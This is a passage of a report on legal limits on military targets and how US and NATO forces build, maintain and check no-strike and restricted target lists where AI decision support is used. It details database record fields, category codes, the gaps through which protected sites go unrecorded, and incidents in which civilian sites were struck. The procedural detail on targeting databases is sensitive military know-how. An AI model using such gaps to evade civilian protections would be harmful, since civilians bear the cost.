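# Encoding and enforcing targeting restrictions in AI-assisted military targeting

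## Legal limits on targets, the targeting process, and where AI is used

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding whether the attack is lawful and useful, carrying it out and checking the result. Armed forces keep lists to protect civilians during this process. A no-strike list (NSL) holds the schools, hospitals and other entities that a force must not attack while they have protected status. A restricted target list (RTL) holds military targets that the force may attack only in specified ways or with specified approval. Over the past decade, several armed forces have adopted AI software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, and this software can recommend a place that belongs on the no-strike list. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends on the law behind the lists, the staff procedure that applies them, and where in that procedure the software is used.

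### The law on what a force may attack

International humanitarian law, which US documents call the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. The main treaty text on targets is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

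Article 52 gives the test for things, as opposed to people. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Everything else is a civilian object. That closing phrase matters a great deal for any list or database. US joint doctrine, in a passage reproduced in Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, takes the case of a school in which enemy troops have taken up position. The school becomes a military objective, and it may cease to be one when the troops leave. So status mostly follows present use, and a record that was right five years ago does not settle it. ("Purpose" reaches further, to intended or possible future use, which is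 how a civilian runway can qualify once the military runways are out of action.)

Power stations and telephone networks often serve both an army and a city. Lawyers call such objects dual-use, but the United States gives the label no legal force and applies the Article 52 test to them as it would to any other object. If an object meets the test, the proportionality rule covers the harm to civilians who depend on it. The United States also reads "military action" in that test broadly enough to include an enemy's capacity to sustain a war, so more objects qualify as military objectives than under a narrower reading.

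The proportionality rule in Article 51 limits attacks on targets that have already passed the test of distinction. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) explains that the comparison is based on expectations, not results, so a strike that kills more people than a careful staff could have foreseen is not unlawful for that reason alone. An attack aimed at a civilian object, such as a working school, fails the test of distinction and is unlawful regardless of proportionality.

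Article 57 turns these rules into duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

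Most of the argument is over how much checking is "feasible". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* defines the word as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account, and requires diligence rather than every imaginable step. NATO's wording is slightly more demanding in one respect, because it makes attackers responsible for both the facts they had and those "they should reasonably have obtained". Under that wording, a staff that relied on an old map when a newer photograph was easily available would struggle to defend its decision.

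Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a school, a house, a place of worship or another normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. Article 50 has a similar rule for people.

### Which of these rules the United States accepts

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. During the Reagan administration's review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, advised against ratification and concluded that it would need 23 reservations or understandings (National Security Archive, 2023). The administration's main objection was to the treaty's treatment of wars of national liberation. The United States was closer to the treaty on protecting civilians. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, publicly supported the principles that forces must not attack civilians or cause disproportionate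 civilian casualties, and must take practicable precautions.

The United States is bound mostly by customary law, the rules that states must follow because general practice has made them law, with or without a treaty. Air University records that Pentagon lawyers regard as custom the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, as well as two provisions of Additional Protocol I, the Article 52 definition of a military objective and the Article 57 duty of constant care. The *Law of War Manual* also states proportionality as a rule. American officials reject the Protocol's ban on reprisals and its special protection for dams and nuclear power stations, and the Joint Chiefs objected to its clause on cancelling attacks. There is no official master list of these positions. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* reviews US references to try to fill part of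 that gap. Custom also matters for other belligerents, such as Israel and Iran, which Pocar counted among the states that had not ratified the Protocol by 2001.

The US Department of Defense disputed the presumption of civilian use for decades. In the 1980s, the Joint Chiefs argued that decisions in war are almost never free of doubt, and that railways and power plants are "normally civilian" too. From its first edition in 2015, the *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption and also argued that it would reward an enemy for hiding among civilians.

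In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its earlier position and updated its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), a post on West Point's legal blog Articles of War, but noted that the manual does not necessarily represent the views of the whole US government.

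In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, objected that the new text goes beyond the treaty because it applies to every kind of object, even when nobody is in doubt. They called the presumption's standing in customary law unsettled and worried that it could cause hesitation in combat. A footnote in the revision cautions against reading the presumption as a courtroom rule of evidence, and the U.S. Department of Defense stressed on release that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The American wording on a building whose status is in doubt is now at least as protective as the treaty's, but how much information it takes to displace the presumption is still a matter of judgment.

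### Protected status, conditions on valid targets, and orders

A force may hold its fire for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse because each can appear on a screen as a warning next to a building.

No-strike entities are places that are off limits because they are civilian or specially protected. Their protection comes from the law, which the no-strike list only records, so an unlisted school is as protected as a listed one. The list can also include entities that the law does not protect. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, Germany stated that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, may list an entity for policy reasons, and that attacking it would then not necessarily break the law.

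Restricted targets are valid military objectives that may be attacked only under specified conditions. For example, if a power station supplies both an air-defence network and a city's water pumps, the commander might keep it as a target but require a higher headquarters to approve any attack on it.

Rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation that state when, against what and on whose authority force may be used. They can be stricter than the law, but NATO states that none of its targeting guidance can permit what the law forbids. The North Atlantic Council also authorises a level of expected civilian harm for each operation. The commander may approve attacks up to that level, and must send anything above it to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe and ultimately to the Council. Commanders predict this harm through collateral damage estimation, a procedure that covers civilians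 and civilian objects near a target, and NATO describes the result as a probability, not a certainty. Member states add their own limits, and a senior officer from each country refers targets outside those limits to their own capital.

The most serious mistake is to treat a protected place as if it were only restricted. A general can approve an attack on a restricted site such as a power station, but nobody's approval can make a working school a lawful target.

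### From objective to strike

NATO's 2016 doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The US military has its own joint targeting cycle, which uses much of the same vocabulary.

The cycle starts when the commander states what the operation must achieve and within what limits. Suppose, in another invented case, that one objective is to stop an enemy's rocket fire. In the next step, target development, analysts study how the enemy makes, moves and launches rockets, look for the points where interference would matter most, and settle on a warehouse that they believe stores rocket motors. In the American system, they then build an electronic target folder on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) makes the regional command responsible for such folders and for its target lists. Much of the underlying intelligence is stored in a shared database, the Modernized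 Integrated Database. Only designated organisations can alter its controlled records, so an analyst elsewhere who spots an error has to submit a change request.

The warehouse then goes through two checks, vetting and validation. At vetting, intelligence staff use all their sources to confirm that it does what the folder claims. At validation, the staff ask whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind the folder are accurate and credible. A target can pass vetting and fail validation, for instance if the warehouse holds rocket motors but stands in a district that the rules of engagement exclude. An error at vetting is harder to recover from, because the lawyers at validation may then reason correctly from a false fact, as could happen if the warehouse became a clinic last year and nobody noticed.

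Once the warehouse has been validated, a subordinate command nominates it for the joint target list (JTL), the list of validated targets without special restrictions, and staff rank it against the others. In the third phase, planners work out which capability, lethal or not, could produce the effect the commander wants, and refine the estimate of civilian harm. In the fourth phase, the commander gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit. In the fifth phase, the unit plans and carries out the attack, and staff must obtain a last positive identification of the target. In the final phase, assessment, analysts estimate what the attack did, and the target may go through the cycle again as a result.

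The process above is for deliberate targeting, in which the force knows about the target beforehand and either schedules the attack or holds it ready on call. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff did not find, locate or select in time to schedule, including unexpected ones. NATO divides it into steps, from finding the target and fixing its position to tracking, engaging and assessing it. In a single step just before the attack, staff check the target against collateral damage limits, rules of engagement and target restrictions, and obtain final approval. If the target was unexpected, they may also have to do all of its development and validation in the time available. The legal duty to verify is the same in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but less verification is feasible when time is short, and hurried staff will rely more on what is already in the database.

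### What AI does in the process

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to find, rank or recommend targets or plans, while people decide whether to attack. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace decision support to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from data instead. Wood and colleagues also object to talking about "military AI" in general, because a face-recognition tool and a target-ranking tool fail in different ways. The objection is a good one here, since the term covers at least five separate jobs.

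- **Image recognition** picks out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain from drone and satellite pictures. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.
- **Data fusion** combines imagery, radar, intercepted communications and other feeds into one picture.
- **Ranking** orders possible targets by importance or by some score.
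- **Nomination** puts a particular place or person forward for attack.
- **Drafting** produces reports, material for target files, or courses of action that match a target with a unit and a weapon.

Militaries use AI mostly in target development, with some use for drafting in the later planning phases. A recognition model may correctly identify a truck beside a building. But whether the building is a military objective depends on how it is being used, the circumstances at the time, and the military advantage of attacking it, and the image may show none of these.

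The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the US military's targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. It now combines data from many sources, generates and ranks target lists, and proposes which unit should strike and how. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, roughly 340 a day, but its count does not separate out the targets Maven proposed.

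Much of the public detail on Maven comes from a talk that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave at Palantir's own conference, which is better evidence of what the software can do than of how staffs used it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) described the extent of its use in Iran as unclear, and by May nobody had confirmed a role for AI in the strike on a school in Minab. Maven's components also change. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, has been part of the system since late 2024. Klare wrote in May 2026 that the Pentagon had since barred Anthropic, which had refused work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and was bringing in OpenAI and others. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

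Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel helps locate and evaluate buildings, tunnels and other physical targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Lavender is essentially a database of individuals that scores each person on signs such as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Press reports describe AI-assisted target selection in the Gaza war, but Wood and colleagues noted in February 2026 that public information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israel Defense Forces call their information systems "merely tools for analysts", and Israel maintains that a person approves every attack. Outsiders cannot easily check the interviews and official statements against each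 other because Israel has not opened the systems to independent examination.

### Recommending a target and attacking one

All three systems make recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target without a person's input at that moment. Such weapons, including missiles that home in on radar emissions, have existed for decades. Ukrainian firms now sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. Wood and colleagues argue that the two kinds of system raise different concerns. With an autonomous weapon, the main question is whether the machine is reliable enough for the task its operators set it. A decision-support system may be equally fallible, but there is a person between its output and the attack, and much depends on what that person does.

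The US commander in the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Both could be right. Article 57 puts the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and with a decision support system those are still people. But an officer who approves the attack on the warehouse after looking only at the system's output has not independently checked what the warehouse is.

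## How no-strike and restricted target lists are written and kept current

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the most detailed public account of how the United States makes these lists. The Pentagon wrote the instruction, numbered CJCSI 3160.01B, for limited circulation and has since released it. Version D replaced it in May 2021, so some details have probably changed. The text of version D is not public, and Defense Daily described the version between the two as classified.

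The database behind the lists is changing too. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs required commands to keep every no-strike list in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, described the database as "unable to meet current needs". DIA had begun work in 2018 on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which uses AI to automate routine parts of the work. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that DIA's director expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025, but Defense One (2024) put the programme about a year behind plan. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave early 2026 as the new date, with MIDB to retire afterwards. None of these reports confirms that the changeover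 happened, and moving to a new database wouldn't by itself correct old entries.

### What one record contains

A no-strike list is a table with one row per place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a minimum list of columns and even their order from left to right. For an invented school, with invented numbers, the row might look like this (49610 is the real code for such schools):

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
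|---|---|---|
| Country code | The country where the place stands | XX |
| Identification number | The installation, by its "basic encyclopedia" number | 0000XX0417 |
| O-suffix | One facility at that installation | XX002 |
| Record status | Whether the record is active or inactive | A |
| Category code | What the facility is used for | 49610 |
| Name | The facility's own name | Northgate Primary School |
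| Coordinates | The centre of the facility | (a latitude and longitude) |
| Derivation method | How analysts obtained the coordinates | Stereo imagery |

A base and a clinic inside it can share an identification number but have different suffixes. In their 2016 target standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the number and suffix together as a facility's unique identity and forbid analysts to record two primary functions as one facility. But if analysts decide that a site has one primary function and several secondary ones, they give the record a single category code, for the primary function, and put the others in a written description. A search by code would then miss a clinic that analysts had judged to be a secondary function of a barracks.

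The method used to derive a position matters because some methods are much more accurate than others. The Joint Chiefs rank the sources, with stereo imagery at the top, and warn that positions from coarser sources are too inaccurate for the automated tools that estimate civilian harm. Even a perfect centre point doesn't show where a school's grounds end, so facilities need corner-point boundaries. Their instruction encourages producers to supply a polygon, which is a digital outline of the site, and an estimate of how long people will occupy it. The estimate would be most useful for sites such as refugee camps, which may be gone in a year.

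A command that wants to put an inactive record on a target list should first have the facility reassessed. But an inactive record with a protected category code can stay on the no-strike list, so a hospital can remain listed even when it is unclear whether it is still open.

The minimum columns don't include the date on which anyone last confirmed what the place was used for, or a reason for the protection beyond what the category code implies. The full database record can hold more, but a planner reading the exported table couldn't tell whether a school was last checked a month ago or nine years ago.

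### How category codes produce the first list

Analysts start a no-strike list by querying the database for a core set of category codes. The codes run from general to specific. For example, codes beginning 434 cover medical facilities, with 43410 for hospitals, 43420 for clinics and 43450 for blood banks. Codes beginning 496 cover civilian schools, including nurseries and orphanages. The core set also includes nuclear power plants, water supply, sewage works, dikes and dams, medical schools, refugee camps, prisoner-of-war camps, prisons, religious and cultural sites, libraries, diplomatic missions and the premises of non-governmental organisations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the law of war makes these codes compulsory for any list, and commands can add others to suit their rules of engagement.

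The instruction also sorts no-strike facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I contains most of the places just named, along with industrial plants whose destruction could release toxic chemicals and facilities that support human space flight. Military hospitals are in it as well as civilian ones. Category II holds the rest of civilian life:

- housing, including family housing on military property;
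- meeting places such as stadiums, theatres, parks and markets;
- public utilities and services, from power stations to fire stations and banks;
- places that store, process or sell food.

Sensitivity is different from legal protection, so a civilian apartment block in Category II is just as unlawful a target as a school. But the category affects whether a place gets onto the first list. The core codes cover almost all of Category I but only water supply in Category II. Homes, markets and power stations reach the list only if a command adds their codes or somebody nominates them individually. Under the 2016 standards, some no-strike facilities, such as residential areas, don't justify a database record. The list was never meant to include every civilian object, so a building's absence from it is very weak evidence that the building is a lawful target.

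One passage on Category II could mislead a careless reader, because it makes a site's loss of protection depend on "whether the military advantage to be gained outweighs" legal and policy concerns. That test makes sense for a site that a government listed as a matter of policy. But a large military advantage isn't enough to remove protection from a site protected by law, because Article 52 also requires that the site make an effective contribution to military action. Elsewhere, the instruction correctly ties protection to a site's nature, location, purpose or use.

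A query can find only what somebody has recorded and coded correctly, and analysts don't have time to record everywhere equally well. If a command has target lists, analysts look for no-strike entities with those targets in mind. Without target lists or designated areas of interest, they work by region, and within urban areas they start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, other cities in order of size, and finally towns of fewer than 20,000 people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's earlier *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) warned that commands could not count on the same level of detail for countries outside the intelligence agencies' priorities. This is a reasonable way to ration analysts' time, but it means the thinnest records are likely to be those of small towns in countries where nobody expected to fight.

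### How an entry is added, checked and sent out

Proposals to add a site come from whoever knows about it, which may be an intelligence agency, a military unit, an ally, the State Department or an aid organisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff can't require bodies outside the Defense Department to report, but say that US agencies and coalition partners should report where they operate. A good nomination gives the date, country, name, coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of the site, and the number of people there and their working hours if known. People with access to the database submit nominations electronically. Commands are also told to expect information by fax, phone, e-mail or personal visit, and a coordinator enters it for people without access.

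The nomination then goes to the organisation responsible for that type of record. DIA's National Center for Medical Intelligence, for example, maintains the medical codes, while another DIA division looks after schools, religious buildings and diplomatic sites. The responsible organisation confirms that the category code is right, and DIA checks the entry for errors. The instruction names four in particular:

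- **Inaccurate city-centre coordinates.** An analyst who knows only which city a hospital is in might enter the middle of the city as its position, leaving the real building unmarked.
- **Several numbers or names for one place.** Staff may update one record and leave its duplicate unchanged.
- **A number that doesn't match the name.** A correct entry for one site can then end up attached to another.
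- **A wrong category code or O-suffix.** A clinic coded as an office won't come up in a search for medical facilities.

All four faults occur in existing records, so checking for them would never reveal a hospital that nobody has entered. The fourth check could catch an entry that has become outdated, but only if the person checking has newer information about the place.

The Joint Chiefs let commands protect a site before verification is complete, because verification takes time. They call adding an unverified site to the list early "a prudent action" if it is at risk, and they require efforts to identify and locate it as soon as possible. A mistaken addition could temporarily keep a commander from striking a legitimate target, but that is a much smaller harm than bombing a clinic that was still awaiting verification.

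The geographic combatant commander, the senior US officer for a region, approves the list after staff coordinate it with military lawyers, civil affairs officers and coalition liaisons. The main copy goes out through MIDB. Allied units that aren't connected to the database get theirs by e-mail, message or web posting, and operators can display the list as an overlay on a battle-management map. According to the instruction, delays in sending out changes raise the risk of unintended harm. A saved e-mail copy can go out of date because it doesn't update when the list changes.

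Keeping the approved list current is the weakest part of the procedure. The Joint Chiefs ask for "frequent and routine reviews" but give no interval. They also let commands review only additions and deletions, reasoning that staff have already verified the original entries. That saves a lot of work, but an entry that was right when first verified can be wrong three years later and never be reviewed. The imagery that analysts use to estimate civilian harm before a strike has an age limit, but according to a footnote, that limit is not a standard for updating the database.

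Target lists have a stricter rule than no-strike lists. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each joint force sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a target may be. A target past that limit should come off the list until analysts vet it and commanders validate it again. This may protect civilians better than anything in the no-strike procedure, because a military site that has become a school should eventually drop off the target list even if nobody nominates the school for the no-strike list. But a long limit would leave the old description in use for years.

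### A school inside a military base

Civilian places inside military bases are the hardest case for a system that gives each installation a number. There are separate category codes for family housing on military property and for monuments and statues on military bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each such place to be recorded as a facility associated with the installation, with its own outline, suffix and category code. Planners must assume that these places host protected functions unless somebody confirms otherwise.

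Suppose that Northgate Primary School, the school in the table, stands in one corner of Northgate Barracks, a walled compound 900 metres long and 600 metres wide. The barracks is a valid military target. If analysts follow the rule, the database holds two records:

| Name | Identification number | O-suffix | Category code | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Barracks | 0000XX0417 | XX001 | A military code | Joint target list |
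| Northgate Primary School | 0000XX0417 | XX002 | 49610 | No-strike list |

The commander can still order an attack on the barracks, but planners have to treat the school as a civilian object near the target, even without proof that children are taught there. They must look for ways to spare it and weigh the harm they still expect against the military advantage. They could stop treating the building as protected if intelligence confirmed that it was a classroom block for recruits.

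Now suppose that nobody creates the second record. The database is left with this:

| Name | Identification number | O-suffix | Category code | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Barracks | 0000XX0417 | XX001 | A military code | Joint target list |

The outline of the barracks now covers the school and its playground. A search for civilian schools finds nothing at Northgate, and a comparison of the target list with the no-strike list finds no conflict. All four error checks also find nothing, because the barracks record contains none of the errors they look for. If a planner later asks for the buildings inside the compound, the school appears as another building in a valid military target.

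The school has the same legal protection in the second version, and the duty to verify still applies. But someone first has to notice that the building might not be part of the barracks. A recent photograph showing a painted playground might be enough, as might a school's web page or information from a local resident.

Even when the school and the barracks each have a record, their shared identification number creates a further risk. Software that matched records by that number and ignored the suffix couldn't tell the two apart, so it might block a lawful attack on the barracks or apply the barracks' validation to the school.

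### What a restricted target entry must state

The restricted target list (RTL) needs a different sort of record because its entries are valid military targets with conditions attached. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each entry to state the restriction, exactly how it limits an attack, who imposed it and why, when it began, how long it lasts, and who may lift it. The reasons include the risk of civilian harm, politics, environmental damage and intelligence. For instance, a force might leave an enemy radio station alone because it learns more by listening to the station.

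The 2016 standards include a made-up sample entry for a communications relay centre. In the entry, an admiral restricts lethal operations against the centre for 90 days. Anyone planning an operation must first coordinate with a CIA office, which may approve removing the restriction. Some restrictions ban all attacks on a target, but it remains a valid military target, and someone with the right authority can lift the ban.

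The 2015 instruction requires the no-strike list and the restricted target list (RTL) to be "separate and distinct". A school entered on the RTL by mistake would appear to be a target that could be struck with permission. Planners treat the joint target list (JTL) and the RTL together as a "menu" of targets for an operation, and no-strike entities do not belong on it. The database makes the separation a little harder to keep. The Joint Chiefs state that the no-strike list is not a target list, but MIDB stores it under the "target list" label "for ease of use". Anyone who exports everything under that label also has to check the list type to tell no-strike entities from targets.

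### Dual use and the loss of protection

Dual-use entities do not fit neatly on either list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count a site as dual-use only while it is in both military and civilian use. A school where fighters store ammunition in one wing while lessons continue in the other may be dual-use, but if the pupils left months ago and the whole building is now an arsenal, it is solely a military target. Commanders use current intelligence to decide which applies. When staff estimate casualties, they still count civilians inside a dual-use facility as civilians, regardless of the rules of engagement for attacking it.

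Only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change the status of an entity on the no-strike list, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. In an ordinary case, staff have to complete several steps before an attack:

1. They update the database to show the new use. For a site that has become wholly military, they create a second record with a military or "hostile" category code. For a dual-use site, they add a remark and keep the protected code.
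2. They take the entity off the no-strike list and record the time and the reason.
3. They place it on the JTL, or on the RTL if the commander wants conditions.

The original civilian record stays in the database beside the hostile one. This is sensible because the site may become a school again, but it means a planner can't tell from the category code alone whether a place is protected. The same school code may belong to a school in session, a dual-use site or a building used to store rockets, so the planner also has to read the remarks, any second record and the current lists.

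Hospitals must also be given a warning. Under the First Geneva Convention, which the instruction cites in a footnote, a hospital's protection may cease only after the warning has been ignored. The warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

The Joint Chiefs allow a force to attack an entity on the no-strike list without first moving it to a target list if intelligence confirms military use of the site and the need to strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. Both exceptions apply unless the Secretary of Defense has expressly limited that authority. It would be unreasonable to make soldiers under fire from a school wait for a database entry. The first exception is more open to error, because the intelligence gets less scrutiny from others when the strike is rushed.

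After a site has lost protection, the instruction recommends periodic reviews of the intelligence but doesn't require them. If there is no sign within 12 months that the site is returning to its original use, commands should work with the responsible analysts to remove the civilian record and leave only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed entity under review. Deleting the record reduces clutter in the database but makes a later return to civilian use easier to miss. If the hypothetical school reopens in the fourteenth month, a planner who looks up the site will find only the military record. The age limit for target intelligence might then be the best remaining safeguard.

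These steps all apply to a protected place that becomes military. The instruction has no matching procedure for a military building that becomes civilian. Someone would presumably have to notice the change and submit the building as a new nomination. The strike on the school in Minab raised questions about this kind of change.

### Earlier and allied lists

NATO uses the same two kinds of list, and Germany's reservation on policy entries applies in much the same way to the American system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff base the no-strike list mainly on the law of war but also allow entries that protect relations with allies or local people. Combining the two kinds of entry is convenient for pilots, who must avoid both, but it makes removing an entry harder for a commander because the minimum columns don't show which kind it is. A government can drop a policy entry whenever its policy changes,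 but a legal entry must stay for as long as the facts that protect the place remain true.

According to the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the conduct of the 1991 Gulf War, American planners compiled a joint no-fire list of historical, archaeological, economic, religious and politically sensitive sites in Iraq and Kuwait. They also had analysts search a six-mile area around each planned target for schools, hospitals and mosques, so the protection of many ordinary civilian places depended on these searches.

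An analyst who searches the area around a target can find a school that nobody has recorded, which a query of recorded sites would miss. Such a search does less to protect people inside the target. On 13 February 1991, US aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that planners had identified as a command post, and killed hundreds of civilians who were sheltering there. Neither a list of sensitive sites nor a search of the surrounding streets would have corrected that mistake, because planners needed to know who was using the bunker at night.

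### When aid organisations report their own locations

Humanitarian notification systems, often called deconfliction systems, are meant to give armed forces information from the people who run sites such as clinics, who know better than any analyst whether they are open. An aid organisation sends the coordinates of its clinics, offices or convoys either directly to the warring parties or to the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, which passes them on. After a notification, the parties can't claim they didn't know, but like a list entry, it doesn't create legal protection. In the US system, these notifications should feed into the nomination process, and the premises of non-governmental organisations have their own category code, 77870.

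These notification systems had a poor record in Syria. OCHA gave Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition the locations of hospitals and other sites in the opposition-held north-west, and attacks on them continued. A UN board of inquiry examined a small number of strikes and reported in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had highly probably carried out several of them. *The New York Times* had reported in 2019 that some relief groups submitted wrong coordinates and UN staff failed to catch them, which is the sort of error DIA's checks are meant to find. But accurate coordinates didn't reliably keep hospitals safe either, and some Syrian doctors came to suspect that the attackers were using the list to find hospitals. A notification system can help a force avoid hospitals only if it wants to avoid them. Russia withdrew from the arrangement in June 2020.

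The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen maintained a no-strike list, which it said it respected. In August 2016 a coalition air strike killed 19 people at a hospital in Abs supported by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF said it had repeatedly given the hospital's coordinates to all the parties. In June 2018 another strike hit a newly built MSF cholera treatment centre in Abs that had not yet taken in patients. MSF said it had sent the coalition that location in writing about a dozen times, but the coalition's investigators disputed that MSF had done enough to secure the site's protection. If MSF's account is right, the coalition received the information and still struck the site. An aid organisation that sends a location can't see whether it is added to the list that planners consult.

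On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones in Gaza struck three World Central Kitchen vehicles one after another, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the convoy's movements with the Israeli army. The army's inquiry called the strike a grave mistake and found that the drone crew had misidentified the passengers as Hamas gunmen, and that details of the plan had not reached the people who carried out the attack. Lists built around fixed coordinates are also poorly suited to convoys, because a convoy's position is out of date within minutes and the crew needs the plan while the vehicles are moving. The vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the army said that the drone's camera couldn't pick it out in the dark. Proposals for machine-readable emblems are meant to address this problem.

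## How a proposed target is checked against the lists

A no-strike list protects a school only if someone compares it with what the force plans to attack. American staffs do this at several points between drawing up a target list and releasing a weapon. They use an identity check to find out whether the target is itself a protected place, and a proximity check to find out whether the attack could harm a protected place nearby.

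The two results call for different responses. If the target is a working school, nobody may attack it. If a working school stands across the road from an ammunition store, the store is still a lawful target. Staff then estimate the harm to the school, look for ways to reduce it and weigh the rest against the military advantage. Staff who confuse the two results might drop a lawful target because of a nearby clinic that the attack would not have harmed, or respond to finding a school on the target list by choosing a smaller bomb instead of calling off the attack.

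### Comparing the lists with each other

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each regional command to verify that nothing on its no-strike list (NSL) is also on the joint target list (JTL) or the restricted target list (RTL). Whenever one of the three changes, the command has to compare it with the others again. What a match means depends on the lists involved:

| Lists compared | What a match means | What staff do |
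|---|---|---|
| NSL and JTL | The records contradict each other | Establish which is right and correct the other before an attack |
| NSL and RTL | The records contradict each other, and permission to strike a restricted target doesn't settle it | The same |
| JTL and RTL | The target is valid but has conditions attached | Follow the conditions or ask the right authority to lift them |

Suppose a command validates a warehouse on Monday and puts it on the JTL, and on Tuesday an aid organisation reports that it has opened a clinic there. When the command adds the clinic to the NSL, it compares the lists again and finds the building on both. If it compared the lists only when nominating targets, it would have missed the overlap.

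But the comparison starts only when a list changes. If a building becomes a clinic and nobody reports it, no list changes and staff have nothing to find. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in Minab, but that the note was in a separate intelligence tool, where a comparison of lists would not have found it.

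The rule on comparing lists doesn't specify which fields staff should match. Matching by identification number is fast, but it misses a hospital that appears in the database twice under different numbers, once as a hospital and once as a barracks. Matching by name is even less reliable, because one Arabic or Persian name can have several English spellings. Matching by location would catch the duplicate hospital, since both outlines cover the same ground. But it would also report an overlap between the invented Northgate Barracks and the primary school inside it, even though both entries are correct. Staff, or the software they use, must therefore be able to distinguish two records of one building from a small protected building inside a larger target.

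### Short-notice targets and the last check before an attack

Scheduled targets go through these comparisons while planners still have time to debate them. A dynamic target, such as a rocket launcher that has just appeared on a drone feed, hasn't been through any. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require staff to check every dynamic target against the NSL, both to confirm that it isn't protected and to address possible harm to anything nearby.

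Staff must also verify every target, scheduled or not, against the latest NSL before the attack. This can catch a site that was added to the list after planners cleared the target. How current the list is depends on how often commands send it out. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides that became public in a lawsuit, describes daily updates. The 2015 instruction calls only for a frequency that suits the pace of operations. Even with daily updates, a clinic added at noon could be missing from the copy a crew checks that evening.

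If no certified analyst is available in the field to estimate the harm, a forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew can do it, usually as a spoken call. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as "a degraded mode" that creates more risk, and want somebody in the approval chain to be a certified analyst. Some weapons, including tank guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, are exempt from the formal estimate on the grounds that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds land, not from their explosive effects. Staff still have to check the target against the NSL when these weapons are used.

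The instruction also warns that the estimation method should not be "the sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". That is reasonable once the target is known to be legal, but it isn't a reason to hurry while its legality is in doubt.

### Measuring how close is too close

For the proximity check, staff need the aimpoint, the outlines of protected places nearby and the distance within which the weapon could do harm. They also have to allow for errors of position, because the weapon may land off its aimpoint and the school may not be exactly where the database puts it. A cautious rule is to flag a protected place when:

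*distance ≤ effect radius + target error + site error*

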